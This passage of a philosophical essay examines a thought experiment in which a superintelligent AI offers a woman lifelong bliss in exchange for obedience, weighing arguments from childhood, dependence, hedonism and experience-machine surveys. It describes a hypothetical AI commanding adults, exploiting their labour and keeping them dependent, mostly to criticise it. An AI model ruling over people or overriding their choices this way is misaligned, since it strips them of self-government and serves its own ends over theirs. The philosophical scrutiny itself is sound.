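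The defender has a better reply. Bliss may be worth more to Anna than anything her parents gave her, so the arrangement serves her interests as well as the AI's. But wages also serve a cleaner's interests, and her employer isn't acting as her parent. Parents go on feeding a child who has disobeyed them, and Locke thought that nothing could release them from this duty. They may withhold a treat, but a mother who made all her affection depend on obedience, as the AI does with bliss, would be a bad mother.

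Anna does not owe the AI obedience out of gratitude either. According to Locke, a man may owe a benefactor more than he can ever repay, but this gives the benefactor no right to make laws for him. Grown children owe their parents honour and support, but a king can honour his mother without becoming her subject. If Anna has a duty to obey, it must come from her promise.

The defender could give up the gravel and imagine an AI that only orders Anna to do what is good for her. It sends her to the dentist, makes her leave a boyfriend who belittles her, and finds her a job that suits her. This is much more like having a parent, except that Anna's parents expected to stop giving her orders.

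### Authority that is meant to end

Locke compares a child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which support a baby and loosen as it grows until they drop off. He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers. The childhood argument closely resembles Filmer's, because it begins with parents and ends with a ruler over adults. Locke imagines a king who dies just as his heir is born. The baby would be an absolute monarch but would still have to obey his mother, nurse and tutors. Nobody would think this obedience gave them his kingdom, since their authority only made him fit to rule it. In the same way, Anna's obedience as a child prepared her to run her own life, so it is no precedent for handing that life over at forty.

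The American philosopher Joel Feinberg put a similar idea in terms of rights. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a discussion of his work, explains that he thought children have some rights, which he called "rights-in-trust", that adults must save for them until they grow up. A baby can't yet walk, but someone who cuts off its legs violates its right to walk later. A five-year-old can't yet choose a religion or a profession, but her parents can already do things that would take that choice away. Feinberg compares whoever protects these rights to a trustee, who guards them partly against the parents and partly against the child herself.

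On this view, a father who makes his daughter do her homework is looking after choices that will be hers when she grows up. An AI that commands Anna for life will never hand her choices over to her, so it isn't holding them in trust.

Millum, in *No right to an open future*, denies that children have any such distinctive right. He thinks that whatever is sound in these claims follows from the child's interests or from other, uncontroversial rights. If he is correct, a hedonist could defend the offer by saying that a future with only one option serves a child's interests perfectly well, provided that the option is lifelong bliss. Feinberg's objection would then depend on whether running one's own life is one of a person's interests, and facts about childhood can't settle that question about well-being.

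In *What is a child?*, the philosopher Tamar Schapiro (1999) starts from the thought that treating a person like a child, roughly "as if her life is not quite her own to lead", is wrong unless she really is one. Schapiro argues that people are children because they do not yet have a settled self to lead their lives. PLATO's *What is a child*, from an American organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, explains that she thinks children acquire this self partly through play. A boy who pretends to be a pirate one day and a vet the next is trying out ways of being somebody. Adults have a duty to help children "work their way out of childhood".

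Anna has already done this. She has opinions, old friends and a job, and an AI that treated her like a child would put her back into a condition that adults are supposed to help people leave. However, PLATO objects that Schapiro's standard doesn't match ordinary judgements about who is an adult, and plenty of forty-year-olds do seem to be drifting. Gheaus points out that Schapiro means "child" as a status rather than an age, so a drifting adult might still be one. The defender could say that such a man should obey the AI. But if Schapiro is right, the AI should then help him become an adult in this sense and leave him alone once he has.

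None of this yet deals with the girl who died at ten and never became the adult her parents were preparing her to be. Suppose they had known she would die. They would still have made her take her medicine and hold hands at the kerb, but they would probably have let her give up the violin. That suggests parents give orders partly to protect the child now and partly to prepare the adult she will become. Someone who never learns to protect herself may need protection all her life. So the defender can accept everything Locke and Schapiro say about preparation and still claim that Anna needs protecting.

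### Permanent childhood

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville describes a kind of despotism he feared democracies might slide into. The government he imagines is mild and well organised. It looks after people's safety, foresees their needs, runs their affairs and arranges their pleasures. It would resemble a parent, he writes, if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in childhood permanently. It is glad for them to enjoy themselves, as long as they think of nothing else. It rarely forces anyone to act, but it softens and bends their wills until the nation is a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

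Tocqueville's citizens elect this government and console themselves that they chose their guardian. Anna could do the same.

Tocqueville adds a point about motive to Locke's argument. A good mother is pleased when her son learns to cook, even though he then needs her less, whereas a shepherd gains nothing from a sheep that can find its own way. The AI is in the shepherd's position, because the better Anna can manage without it, the less she has to lose by disobeying. Even if its first orders were good for her, it would have a reason to avoid any that made her more independent.

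Still, Tocqueville relies on his readers to be appalled by the image of citizens as a flock. Someone who remembers childhood as the best part of life may ask why remaining a child would be bad.

### What is good about being a child

Philosophers disagree about whether childhood is good for children. What Gheaus calls the "deficiency view" holds that children are unfinished adults, and that childhood matters mainly because it prepares them for adulthood. Sarah Hannan, who defends this view, thinks being a child is bad in several ways. Even small children have plans, and adults keep frustrating those plans, often rightly. Children also depend on their guardians so heavily that if a father has a terrible day, his daughter may have one too.

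If Hannan is right, the childhood argument fails at its second premise, because living under the will of others is bad for children and they go through it because the alternative is worse. That gives no reason to want such a life permanently, just as a patient who puts up with chemotherapy to get well has no reason to want it for life.

But the deficiency view is hard to accept in full. Samantha Brennan imagines a pill that instantly turns newborns into the adults they would have become, without shortening their lives. If childhood were only preparation for adulthood, parents ought to give their babies the pill, but the idea would presumably horrify most of them. *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life* similarly objects that Schapiro's view makes "instantaneous adulthood" desirable.

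Patrick Tomlin, in *Saplings or Caterpillars*, reads Schapiro as making a claim about how much respect and control people owe to adults and to children. He thinks critics who take her to be saying that children's lives go badly have misunderstood her. A very happy child may have no claim to decide where the family lives, while a miserable adult has a right to choose her own flat. If he is right, showing that childhood is delightful doesn't show that anyone may treat adults like children. Anna's life might go well under the AI's orders while she still lacks a kind of control she has a claim to.

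Gheaus thinks that childhood has goods of its own. Children learn fast, invent things and ask philosophical questions that most adults have stopped asking. The psychologist Alison Gopnik links this to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people ignore whatever is irrelevant to a task. It is still immature in children, so they concentrate badly but notice more. To make the most of this, they need free time, room to play and freedom from worry. Gheaus mentions the radical view that it could be good to remain a child forever, like Peter Pan, but she prefers the moderate view that the best life includes both a child's experiments and an adult's long projects. She thinks adults are also "defective children" in a way, because they have lost abilities they once had.

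The Peter Pan view helps the defender most, because it implies that a never-ending childhood could be good. But Gheaus lists goods like curiosity, play and invention, none of which consists in doing as one is told.

Obedience does indirectly help children enjoy these goods. A girl can spend all afternoon damming a stream because somebody else is worrying about the rent. An AI could similarly free Anna's afternoons by taking over her bills and tax return. If Gopnik is right about the brain, she might get less out of them than a child would, but she could still enjoy them. This gives her a reason to want someone to look after her, but no reason to spend the afternoon sorting gravel.

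Gheaus also accepts that parents dominate their children. Ruling out every arbitrary use of parental power would require inspecting families so closely that they lost their intimacy, which children need more than perfect protection. But adults can be close without anyone having that much power. Anna doesn't need a master for intimacy, because she already has a sister she can confide in.

### Good lives of lifelong dependence

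Some people never stop needing the kind of care that children need. The American philosopher Eva Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities, does not speak and will always need someone with her. Sesha loves music and the people around her, and Kittay describes her life as good and often joyful. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that dependence is a normal part of human life, since everyone starts out dependent and most people become dependent again when they are ill or old. She thinks philosophers who treat independent adults as the standard case leave out people who need care and those who provide it.

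If childhood mattered only as preparation, a life like Sesha's would seem to lack a point. Gheaus shows that one version of the deficiency view has a worse implication. It holds that not existing is usually better than existing as a child, which seems to imply a duty to painlessly end the lives of children who will never govern themselves. Hardly anyone would accept such a duty, and that is a strong reason to reject this version.

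Kittay's work therefore gives the defender useful examples of good lives spent entirely dependent on others. But in these lives it is mostly the carer who puts her own wishes aside. She gets up in the night, and learns to tell from a glance that Sesha wants the music on. Carers decide almost everything about Sesha's day, but they are supposed to decide it for Sesha's sake. Kittay says unequal power is unavoidable in such relationships and need not be unjust. She objects to using it against the interests of the person being cared for, and she keeps the word "domination" for this, a narrower use than Pettit's. A carer who made Sesha work for the carer's profit, and played her music only when she had finished, would be abusing her.

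Never having an ability is also different from giving one up. People blind from birth can have excellent lives, but someone who goes blind at forty has lost something. Sesha gives nothing up by letting others run her affairs, because she could not run them herself. Anna can run her own, so a good life for Sesha is poor evidence that Anna would lose nothing by living similarly.

### Whether greater ability gives authority

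The defender's third premise is that adults are much more capable than children, and a superintelligence is at least that much more capable than adults. It doesn't follow that adults should obey a superintelligence, unless parents' authority comes from the gap in ability between them and their children.

Locke accepts that people differ in age, virtue and talent, but says they all still have an equal right not to be subject to another person's will. In his view, a son becomes free once he can understand and follow the rules he lives under, even if he is still much less intelligent than his father.

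People don't ordinarily think that greater intelligence gives someone the right to make another person's decisions. A Nobel laureate who moves in next door doesn't acquire the right to choose her neighbour's job. If intelligence did give her that right, they would both have to obey anyone cleverer who moved into the street, and the superintelligence would have to obey a more intelligent successor.

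The defender could point out that Locke did not think authority over an adult is always wrong, since he held that people who never become able to reason must stay under guardians all their lives. But Anna seems to be well above the threshold of reason at which he thought guardianship should end. She understands the law, pays her rent and can usually tell when someone is lying to her.

The defender can answer that the threshold depends on how difficult the world is. Competence grows gradually, and the law draws its line at eighteen, an age when most people can cope with ordinary human affairs. Conrad (2025) questions the standard liberal way of separating adults from children in *A plea for a child-orientated ethics of childhood*. Even competent adults can't buy certain drugs without a prescription, because most of them know too little about the risks. In an economy run by superintelligences,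 signing a phone contract might be as dangerous for Anna as a busy road is for a toddler.

This is a good reply, but it supports only limited authority. It gives someone a reason to check Anna's contracts and perhaps to stop her signing the worst ones, but not to choose her friends for her, since they have presumably not become harder to understand. And an AI that could run such an economy could also make parts of it safe for people, as parents put a gate at the top of the stairs instead of following the child around.

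Krook's comparison with conservatorship, the legal guardianship of an adult, helps show when courts usually let someone else decide for an adult. Krook writes that a superintelligence would be entirely justified in placing humanity under a conservatorship because people would make worse decisions for themselves, although he thinks they would lose too much freedom. But as Krook himself explains, a judge has to find that the person can't protect her own interests, and courts usually treat conservatorship as a last resort. It isn't enough that somebody else would make better decisions, since that is nearly always true.

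Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears. From 2008 to 2021 she lived under a conservatorship in which her father gained control of her money, her work and her daily schedule. In June 2021 she told a judge, "I just want my life back." Krook takes the case to show how it feels when someone else makes all of a person's decisions, even for her own good. It does, but it isn't a close match, because Anna would have agreed to the arrangement and would feel wonderful. The more telling fact is that Spears was performing on world tours at the time. Many of her supporters could not see how a woman who could do that was unable to run her own life, and one could ask the same about Anna.

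Krook also imagines a very clever self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The car's estimate of the risk may be right, and a father could reasonably keep his nine-year-old at home on the same evidence. But besides estimating the chance of a crash, the owner is deciding how much her friend's birthday matters to her, and being worse than the car at predicting skids doesn't disqualify her from deciding that.

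### Humans who serve ants

If greater ability gave authority, it would be absurd for a more able creature to obey a less able one. Conitzer imagines such obedience in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. He asks whether people could get a superintelligence to do what they want and takes no side on whether such an AI ought to be free, but his humans closely resemble Anna in some ways.

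In the opening memoir, a man is building a bridge for his colony when he hears that an anteater has appeared. He runs there with his spear, caring far more about killing the animal than about his own safety, and afterwards feels deeply satisfied. He finds serving others very rewarding and has no wish to do anything else. Many readers will find his life sad, but the defender can say that this is only because ants are so far beneath him, and that serving a greater mind would be different.

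Suppose he builds the same bridges for creatures as far above him as he is above the ants. He still never finds out what causes disease, or does much else with his abilities, so his life still lacks whatever it lacked before. Some people think that serving a greater being ennobles the servant, and many religious believers say this about God. But they usually believe that God is good and loves them, and don't worship him only for his intelligence.

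The later memoirs complicate the comparison with parents. By the last one, humans have set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council has an engineer building a spaceship to carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand physics would no longer be much like ants. The council might decide simply to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but he thinks this would reflect the humans' ideas about what is good for ants more than anything the ants themselves want. An AI could likewise offer people bliss because it has given up on the rest of what they care about.

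Parents have an advantage over the AI because they were once children themselves, and because their children grow up and tell them what they got wrong. A woman of thirty may be glad that her parents made her learn to swim but still furious that they sent her to boarding school. The AI was never human, and Anna will never become a superintelligence that can look back and judge the AI's decisions. This is a problem for defenders of the argument, because a wider gap in ability makes it more plausible that Anna needs guidance but also makes the AI less like a parent.

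### Care without service

Childhood and lives like Sesha's do show that people can depend on others completely, for decades, without losing what makes a life good. So the fact that Anna would need the AI is a poor objection to the bliss offer. These cases also show that someone who can't protect herself may rightly live under an authority she never agreed to.

Suppose the AI gave Anna bliss, asked for nothing in return and overruled her only when she was about to do something disastrous. Locke wrote that a law which "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" hardly deserves to be called confinement. He meant laws that free adults can understand, and Anna might not always understand why the AI had stopped her. Even so, the comparison with childhood supports this arrangement fairly well, at least in parts of life that have become too dangerous for her to manage alone.

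The actual offer differs most from a child's dependence on a decent parent when Anna's interests conflict with the AI's plans. A decent father would miss his fishing trip if his child fell ill, but Anna has to sort gravel when the AI requires it, even if her sister is ill. Some children have been in a similar position. In early Victorian Britain, eight-year-olds worked in coal mines to earn wages for their parents and profit for the owners, and Parliament made this illegal in 1842.

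## Whether bliss is all that makes a life good

Ordinary childhoods don't show that a life of obedience would be harmless, so Anna has to ask whether the bliss would make up for any harm. A hedonist about well-being thinks obedience wouldn't harm Anna as long as she feels wonderful.

### The hedonist's case for accepting

The argument is short:

1. Only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it, and only pain makes it go badly.
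2. Anna will have far more pleasure, and no more pain, if she accepts the offer than if she refuses it.
3. So her life will go better for her if she accepts.

Neuroscientists may doubt the second premise, but the thought experiment grants it, so the argument depends on the first. The conclusion is only about Anna's own good, so a hedonist could still tell her to refuse if, say, her sister has small children and relies on her help.

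The best reason for the first premise is that people learn that pleasure is good by feeling it. Nobody with a toothache needs an argument that the pain is bad, or that a hot bath afterwards is good. A bored schoolboy is much harder to convince that knowing the causes of the First World War is good for him, and his teacher will probably resort to promising that he will enjoy it or find it useful.

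Hedonists can add that other goods seem to be worth little when nobody enjoys them. Imagine a woman with a devoted husband, a Nobel Prize and complete independence who has taken little pleasure in anything for thirty years. Few people would envy her. If her pleasure came back, her marriage and her work would seem worth having again. A hedonist can explain this simply by saying that they were only ever good for her because of the pleasure they gave. Autonomy would likewise be good for people because they usually enjoy their lives more when they run them themselves, but Anna would not enjoy hers more that way.

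These are good reasons to think that pleasure matters a great deal, but not that it is all that matters. The toothache shows that pain is bad, and the unhappy prizewinner shows at most that a good life needs pleasure. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what is best for people may be to enjoy things that are worth enjoying. On this view, neither the enjoyment nor the worthwhile things would be worth much alone. This explains the prizewinner as well as hedonism does, and it implies that Anna's bliss would be worth more at the children's hospital than among the gravel. To test whether pleasure is enough, we need a case with plenty of pleasure and something else missing.

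### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experiences she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

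Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. He therefore calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

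Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine could turn people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine could produce any result in the real world that they would have produced themselves. He still finds these machines disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

When he returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989), he made the choice permanent and put friendly beings from another galaxy in charge of the machines. He also wrote that people want their free choices to be real, not just seem real. He thought that a connection with reality is important whether or not people want it, and that its importance is why they want it.

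### How the bliss offer differs

Anna would get her bliss in the real world. If she works at the hospital, real children get better, and the friends she eats lunch with exist. The AI has told her the truth about all of it. So a wish for contact with reality gives her no reason to refuse. A wish to do things doesn't either, because she really gives the injections. She also remains a particular sort of person. Her patients could say whether she is gentle or brusque, though it may be hard to tell whether she would stand up to a bullying consultant if the AI always tells her what to do.

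Someone might refuse Nozick's experience machine because she would lose her friends, never do her work, be deceived or lose her free choice, and it is hard to tell which of these led her to refuse. The bliss offer still requires her to give up choosing for herself but removes most of the other reasons, so it is a clearer test of what autonomy is worth.

Nozick wrote that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". If Anna feels ecstatic when a child dies on her ward, something seems wrong with the feeling, whether or not anyone is giving her orders. Nozick also thought people care about how happiness is spread over a life. Most would rather have a life that keeps getting better than one that keeps getting worse, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. Anna's happiness would rise sharply tomorrow and then stay level, although an AI could start her a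 little lower and raise it gradually.

The offer also raises a worry about exploitation that Nozick's machine does not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, is a bad guide to Nozick's case because it reminds viewers that they don't want to be exploited. The bliss offer does this too, since the AI gets something from Anna. She might object to that even if the AI ran her life very well.

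### Asking people whether they would plug in

Nozick asked only his readers, but philosophers have since put the question to students and to people online. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that a man comes to their door and tells them that there has been a mistake, that their brains have been in an experience machine, and that their whole lives so far have been a computer program. The man then asks whether they want to be unplugged.

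When De Brigard told the students nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. That fell to 13 per cent when he told them they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and was 50 per cent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version had 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. In a further version, De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent preferred to stay in the machine.

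De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. It could easily affect how people judge the bliss offer. Suppose Anna has served the AI in bliss since birth, and someone offers to release her into an ordinary life with ordinary moods. Many people who think she should refuse the original offer would probably hesitate to tell her to accept release. If so, they object to the original offer partly because they dislike the change itself, and they care less about self-government than they think.

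But people have good reasons to prefer a familiar life, and one of them is the people in it. Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have been reluctant to lose their friends and families. Weijers tested this on American adults he recruited online. He described a machine that would give them a vastly more enjoyable life, and asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring everyone else. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, so they would lose touch with them whatever they chose. Of these, 68 per cent said they should accept. Much of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from not wanting to lose particular people. That reason doesn't apply to the bliss offer as long as the AI lets Anna see her sister, so more people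 would probably accept bliss on those terms than would enter the machine.

In his best-known experiment, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers first gave Nozick's original question to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 84 per cent refused to plug in. Another 77 students read about a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked these students what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring his family and assuming that the machine works perfectly, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Rowland reprints the question in *Our Intuitions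 about the Experience Machine* (2017).

Boris has no single status quo to preserve, but that explains only part of the change in acceptance. Weijers later estimated that removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more.

The students who sent Boris back to the machine weren't necessarily hedonists. Rowland points out that someone can think reality is good for people and still think that a much more enjoyable life in the machine is better overall. De Brigard's results suggest that many people think this, because far more of his students chose the machine over prison than chose it over Monaco. Likewise, if most people accepted the bliss offer, that wouldn't show they thought autonomy was worthless.

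A change that Weijers made to his wording comes closest to the question about Anna. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 out of 124 (about 60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and 54.5 per cent chose it. Taking real autonomy out of the machine may therefore have lowered the share choosing it by only about six points, and a gap that size between groups this small could easily be chance. Autonomy also wasn't the only thing Weijers changed, because the later version adds that people in the machine didn't really do the things they seemed to do, and neither version required anyone to obey.

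### Bliss in a pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something closer to the bliss offer by replacing the tank with a pill. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), 29 per cent of their participants were willing to use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. And 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities instead, so few of them can have objected to pills as such.

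The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the experience pill directly with the machine. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so refusing it protects them at most from feelings that don't suit their situation, such as delight at a funeral, and not from losing contact with reality. This makes the pill less useful for testing Nozick's argument but more useful for thinking about Anna, because it gives people bliss in their real lives, roughly as the AI's offer does, but without requiring them to obey orders.

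If the pill is a fair guide, nearly half of people would refuse Anna's bliss even if it required no obedience. So if a survey found that half of people refused the bliss offer, that wouldn't show they were defending their autonomy. A better experiment would offer one group the pill alone and another group the same pill in exchange for lifelong obedience. The difference in refusals would show how much the obedience puts people off. A third group could get the second offer but be told that the AI gains nothing from being obeyed, to find out how much of the reluctance is about exploitation.

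People seem to like bliss much less when it replaces everything else. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, without an imaginary world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether a future in which every sentient being was plugged in would be good. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. That future is close to what Anna's whole society might get from an AI that just wanted people out of its way. But because the question was about everyone's future, participants may have considered what is morally right as well as what is good for each person, and some may have found the high disgusting or imagined that it would get boring.

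### Explaining the refusals away

Many people who refuse Nozick's machine may do so for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains the refusals, though his later experiment involving people's families suggests that love explains some of what looked like bias. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still points to status quo bias, along with a dislike of risk.

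Others don't believe the story. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, such as that the machine might break down or not work as promised. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the case in similar ways, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople.

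This problem is probably worse for the bliss offer. Someone told that a superintelligence always keeps its word may still imagine one that doesn't, which would be sensible outside a thought experiment. But then their refusal is evidence that they distrust powerful AIs, not that they think obedience would be bad for Anna even if the AI were completely trustworthy.

Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) has a more ambitious explanation. He thinks the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so that even a preference for reality over pleasure ultimately comes from pleasure. The desire for independence could have the same origin. A teenager is miserable when her mother chooses her clothes and happy when she chooses them herself. By forty she hates being told what to do. She came to hate it because choosing for herself made her happy, but she goes on hating it even when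 an AI would choose better and make her happier.

Silverstein's argument requires pleasure to explain every desire, but people who refuse the machine look like counterexamples because they turn down pleasure. He can reply that they are unconsciously pursuing it, but this is hard to show. It is easier to believe that some of them refuse because they want to avoid the distress they would feel just before plugging in. Nozick tells readers to ignore those few moments of distress, but some probably can't, just as people put off going to the dentist.

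Lin (2015) argues in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that Silverstein's psychology wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. People may have the values they have because those values helped their ancestors reproduce. That wouldn't show that reproducing is the only thing worth doing, or that people judge its value more reliably than the value of anything else. Similarly, Anna may love her independence because it once brought her pleasure, but it may still be good for her in itself.

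Silverstein could make the weaker claim that a desire with this history is poor evidence about what is good. That is reasonable, but natural selection would also have made pleasure seem good to people whether or not it was. To discount the desire but not the apparent goodness of pleasure, he would have to say that people know pleasure is good just by feeling it, which returns the dispute to the toothache example.

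### Comparing two lives instead

Lin thinks the experience machine gives people some reason, though not a decisive one, to reject hedonism. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to ask who would plug in, and instead compares two people who have exactly the same experiences all their lives, one in reality and the other in a machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), who criticise the argument, set it out in three steps: the person in reality is better off; if hedonism is true, she is not better off; so hedonism is false.

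Neither life belongs to the reader, so the reader has no status quo to prefer. The reader also doesn't have to trust the machine, because the description specifies how both lives go. The comparison works like the earlier one between the loved wife and the deceived one.

Rowland asked 81 people online about a version of the experience machine in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Seventy-three (90 per cent) said he should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. He replies that he also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself.

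Weijers and Nicholls see a deeper difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose it, just as she should accept a free lottery ticket. This is a good objection to Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose. It is less damaging to Lin, who asks which life is better, because a hedonist could answer that neither is and still choose the real one just in case. But people who answer surveys may not distinguish the two questions.

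Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different objection. The person in reality writes novels that others read and makes discoveries that others use, while the person in the machine helps nobody. They suspect that people call the real life better because it does more good for others, which doesn't mean it is better for the person who lives it.

### Two nurses with equal bliss

Lin's method needs some changes to fit the bliss offer. Ruth and Clara are nurses at the same children's hospital. They are equally skilled and kind, they live equally long, and their friends are equally fond of them. Both feel between +70 and +100 on Pearce's scale every day of their adult lives, and they have the same total pleasure over their lifetimes.

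Ruth gets her mood from her genes and makes her own decisions. She chose nursing over teaching, moved to Norway for a man, and came back when it didn't work out. Clara gets her mood from an AI. It told her to train as a nurse, then to move to Norway, then to come back, and she obeyed each time. She would have obeyed just as readily if it had told her to sort gravel. The AI gains nothing from this, so nobody is exploiting her.

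The argument against hedonism then goes like this:

1. Ruth's life is better for Ruth than Clara's life is for Clara.
2. If hedonism about well-being is true, the two lives are equally good for the women who live them.
3. So hedonism about well-being is false.

The two women have equal bliss, but their experiences can't be identical. Lin can make his two lives match from the inside because the machine fools the person in it. Clara knows that she is following orders, and hearing an order doesn't feel like making up one's mind. The AI could steer her so subtly that she thought every decision was hers, but then people might object to the deception rather than to her obedience. Or it might never give an order, because it always happened to want what she was about to do. Her life would then match Ruth's, but the only thing wrong with it would be that she would have obeyed if the AI had given an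 order. It is hard to believe that this could make her much worse off.

Equal pleasure is enough for an argument against hedonism, because hedonists think nothing else counts toward well-being. It isn't enough against someone who thinks well-being depends entirely on mental states, including some besides pleasure. That person can say Ruth is better off because she has the experience of deciding things for herself.

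Many people will agree that Ruth has the better life, though probably less confidently than they would choose a real life over a tank. Clara looks after real children, and does it as well as Ruth, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer's objection doesn't apply. Some people may be imagining that Clara is secretly a bit dull, or that the AI will turn on her one day, but the story rules out both. The freebie problem remains, since choosing Ruth's life over Clara's doesn't mean giving up any pleasure. To find out how much someone cares about self-government, we would have to make Ruth less happy than Clara, which raises the separate question of how to weigh self-government against happiness.

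A hedonist will say that the two women are equally well off. Roughly following Silverstein, the hedonist can add that it seems otherwise because people who spend their lives under orders are usually less happy in real life, and it is hard to ignore a lifetime's experience on request.

For desire-satisfaction theorists, the answer again depends on which desires count. If Clara would still like to choose where she lives, she is worse off than Ruth. If the AI has left her wanting only to obey, she may even be better off than Ruth, who wanted things to work out in Norway. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the common view that only hedonists have a problem with Nozick's machine. Some people do want to plug in, and a desire-satisfaction theorist seems to have to say that they would be better off in the tank. The theorist could count only the desires Clara would have if she were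 well informed and thinking for herself. But then the theorist has to explain what thinking for herself would mean after the AI has altered her mind, which is as difficult as it was for consent.

For objective-list theorists, the answer depends on what is on the list. In *Lopsided Lives* (2017), Theron Pummer compares two lives with the same amount of pleasure, one of which has much more of other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Intuitively that life is better, and objective-list theorists can account for this. But Clara has as much knowledge as Ruth and as many friends. Her achievements may count for a little less because the AI planned her career, although she herself sat up until three in the morning with a frightened six-year-old. Unless the list also includes autonomy, Clara has almost everything on it that Ruth has. Anyone who adds autonomy has to explain why it is good for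 people, and the intuition that Ruth's life is better won't satisfy a hedonist.

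## What makes autonomy valuable

Ruth and Clara have the same bliss and do the same job equally well, but Ruth runs her own life and an AI runs Clara's. Anyone who thinks Ruth is better off has to explain why running one's own life is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the word to ancient Greece, where it described cities that governed themselves. A city has obvious reasons not to let foreigners make its laws, since they might make them badly or for their own benefit. We can test whether autonomy matters apart from such reasons by supposing that the superintelligence chooses better for Anna than she would for herself and delivers all the bliss it promises.

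### Autonomy as a means to choosing well

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the strongest reason for society to stay out of people's private lives is that it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He thought even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares most about how their life goes. A colleague may think Anna should apply for her manager's job, but Anna knows she hates drawing up rotas and sleeps badly when she has to tell people off, and she is the one who would be doing the job.

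Mill was comparing people with similar minds. A superintelligence could predict how each job would feel to Anna in five years, so she would no longer be the best judge. His point that people care most about their own well-being holds up better, because in the original bargain the AI sends Anna wherever it needs her, and knowing her feelings perfectly doesn't make it choose for her sake. If it did choose for her sake, neither of Mill's reasons for leaving the decision to her would apply.

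Autonomy has other uses. Mill compares judgement to a muscle, which people strengthen only by using it, so after ten years of obedience Anna might cope badly if the AI broke down. That is a good reason to keep in practice only if the AI might break down, and the thought experiment rules that out. Other people also benefit from her autonomy. Krook points out that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. If a million people voted as the AI told them to, counting their ballots would show only the AI's choice. But making decisions is tiring, and Krook imagines an AI offering people a rest from it in exchange for their autonomy.

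Mill seems to have thought autonomy was more than a means. He admits that someone might be guided along a good path and kept from harm without using their own judgement, but asks what their "comparative worth as a human being" would then be. He also says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his official view that happiness is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* cites *On Liberty* to show that autonomy can play a part even in utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do. But if happiness is the only good, autonomy has value only when it makes people happier, and it would not make Anna happier.

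### People who choose badly

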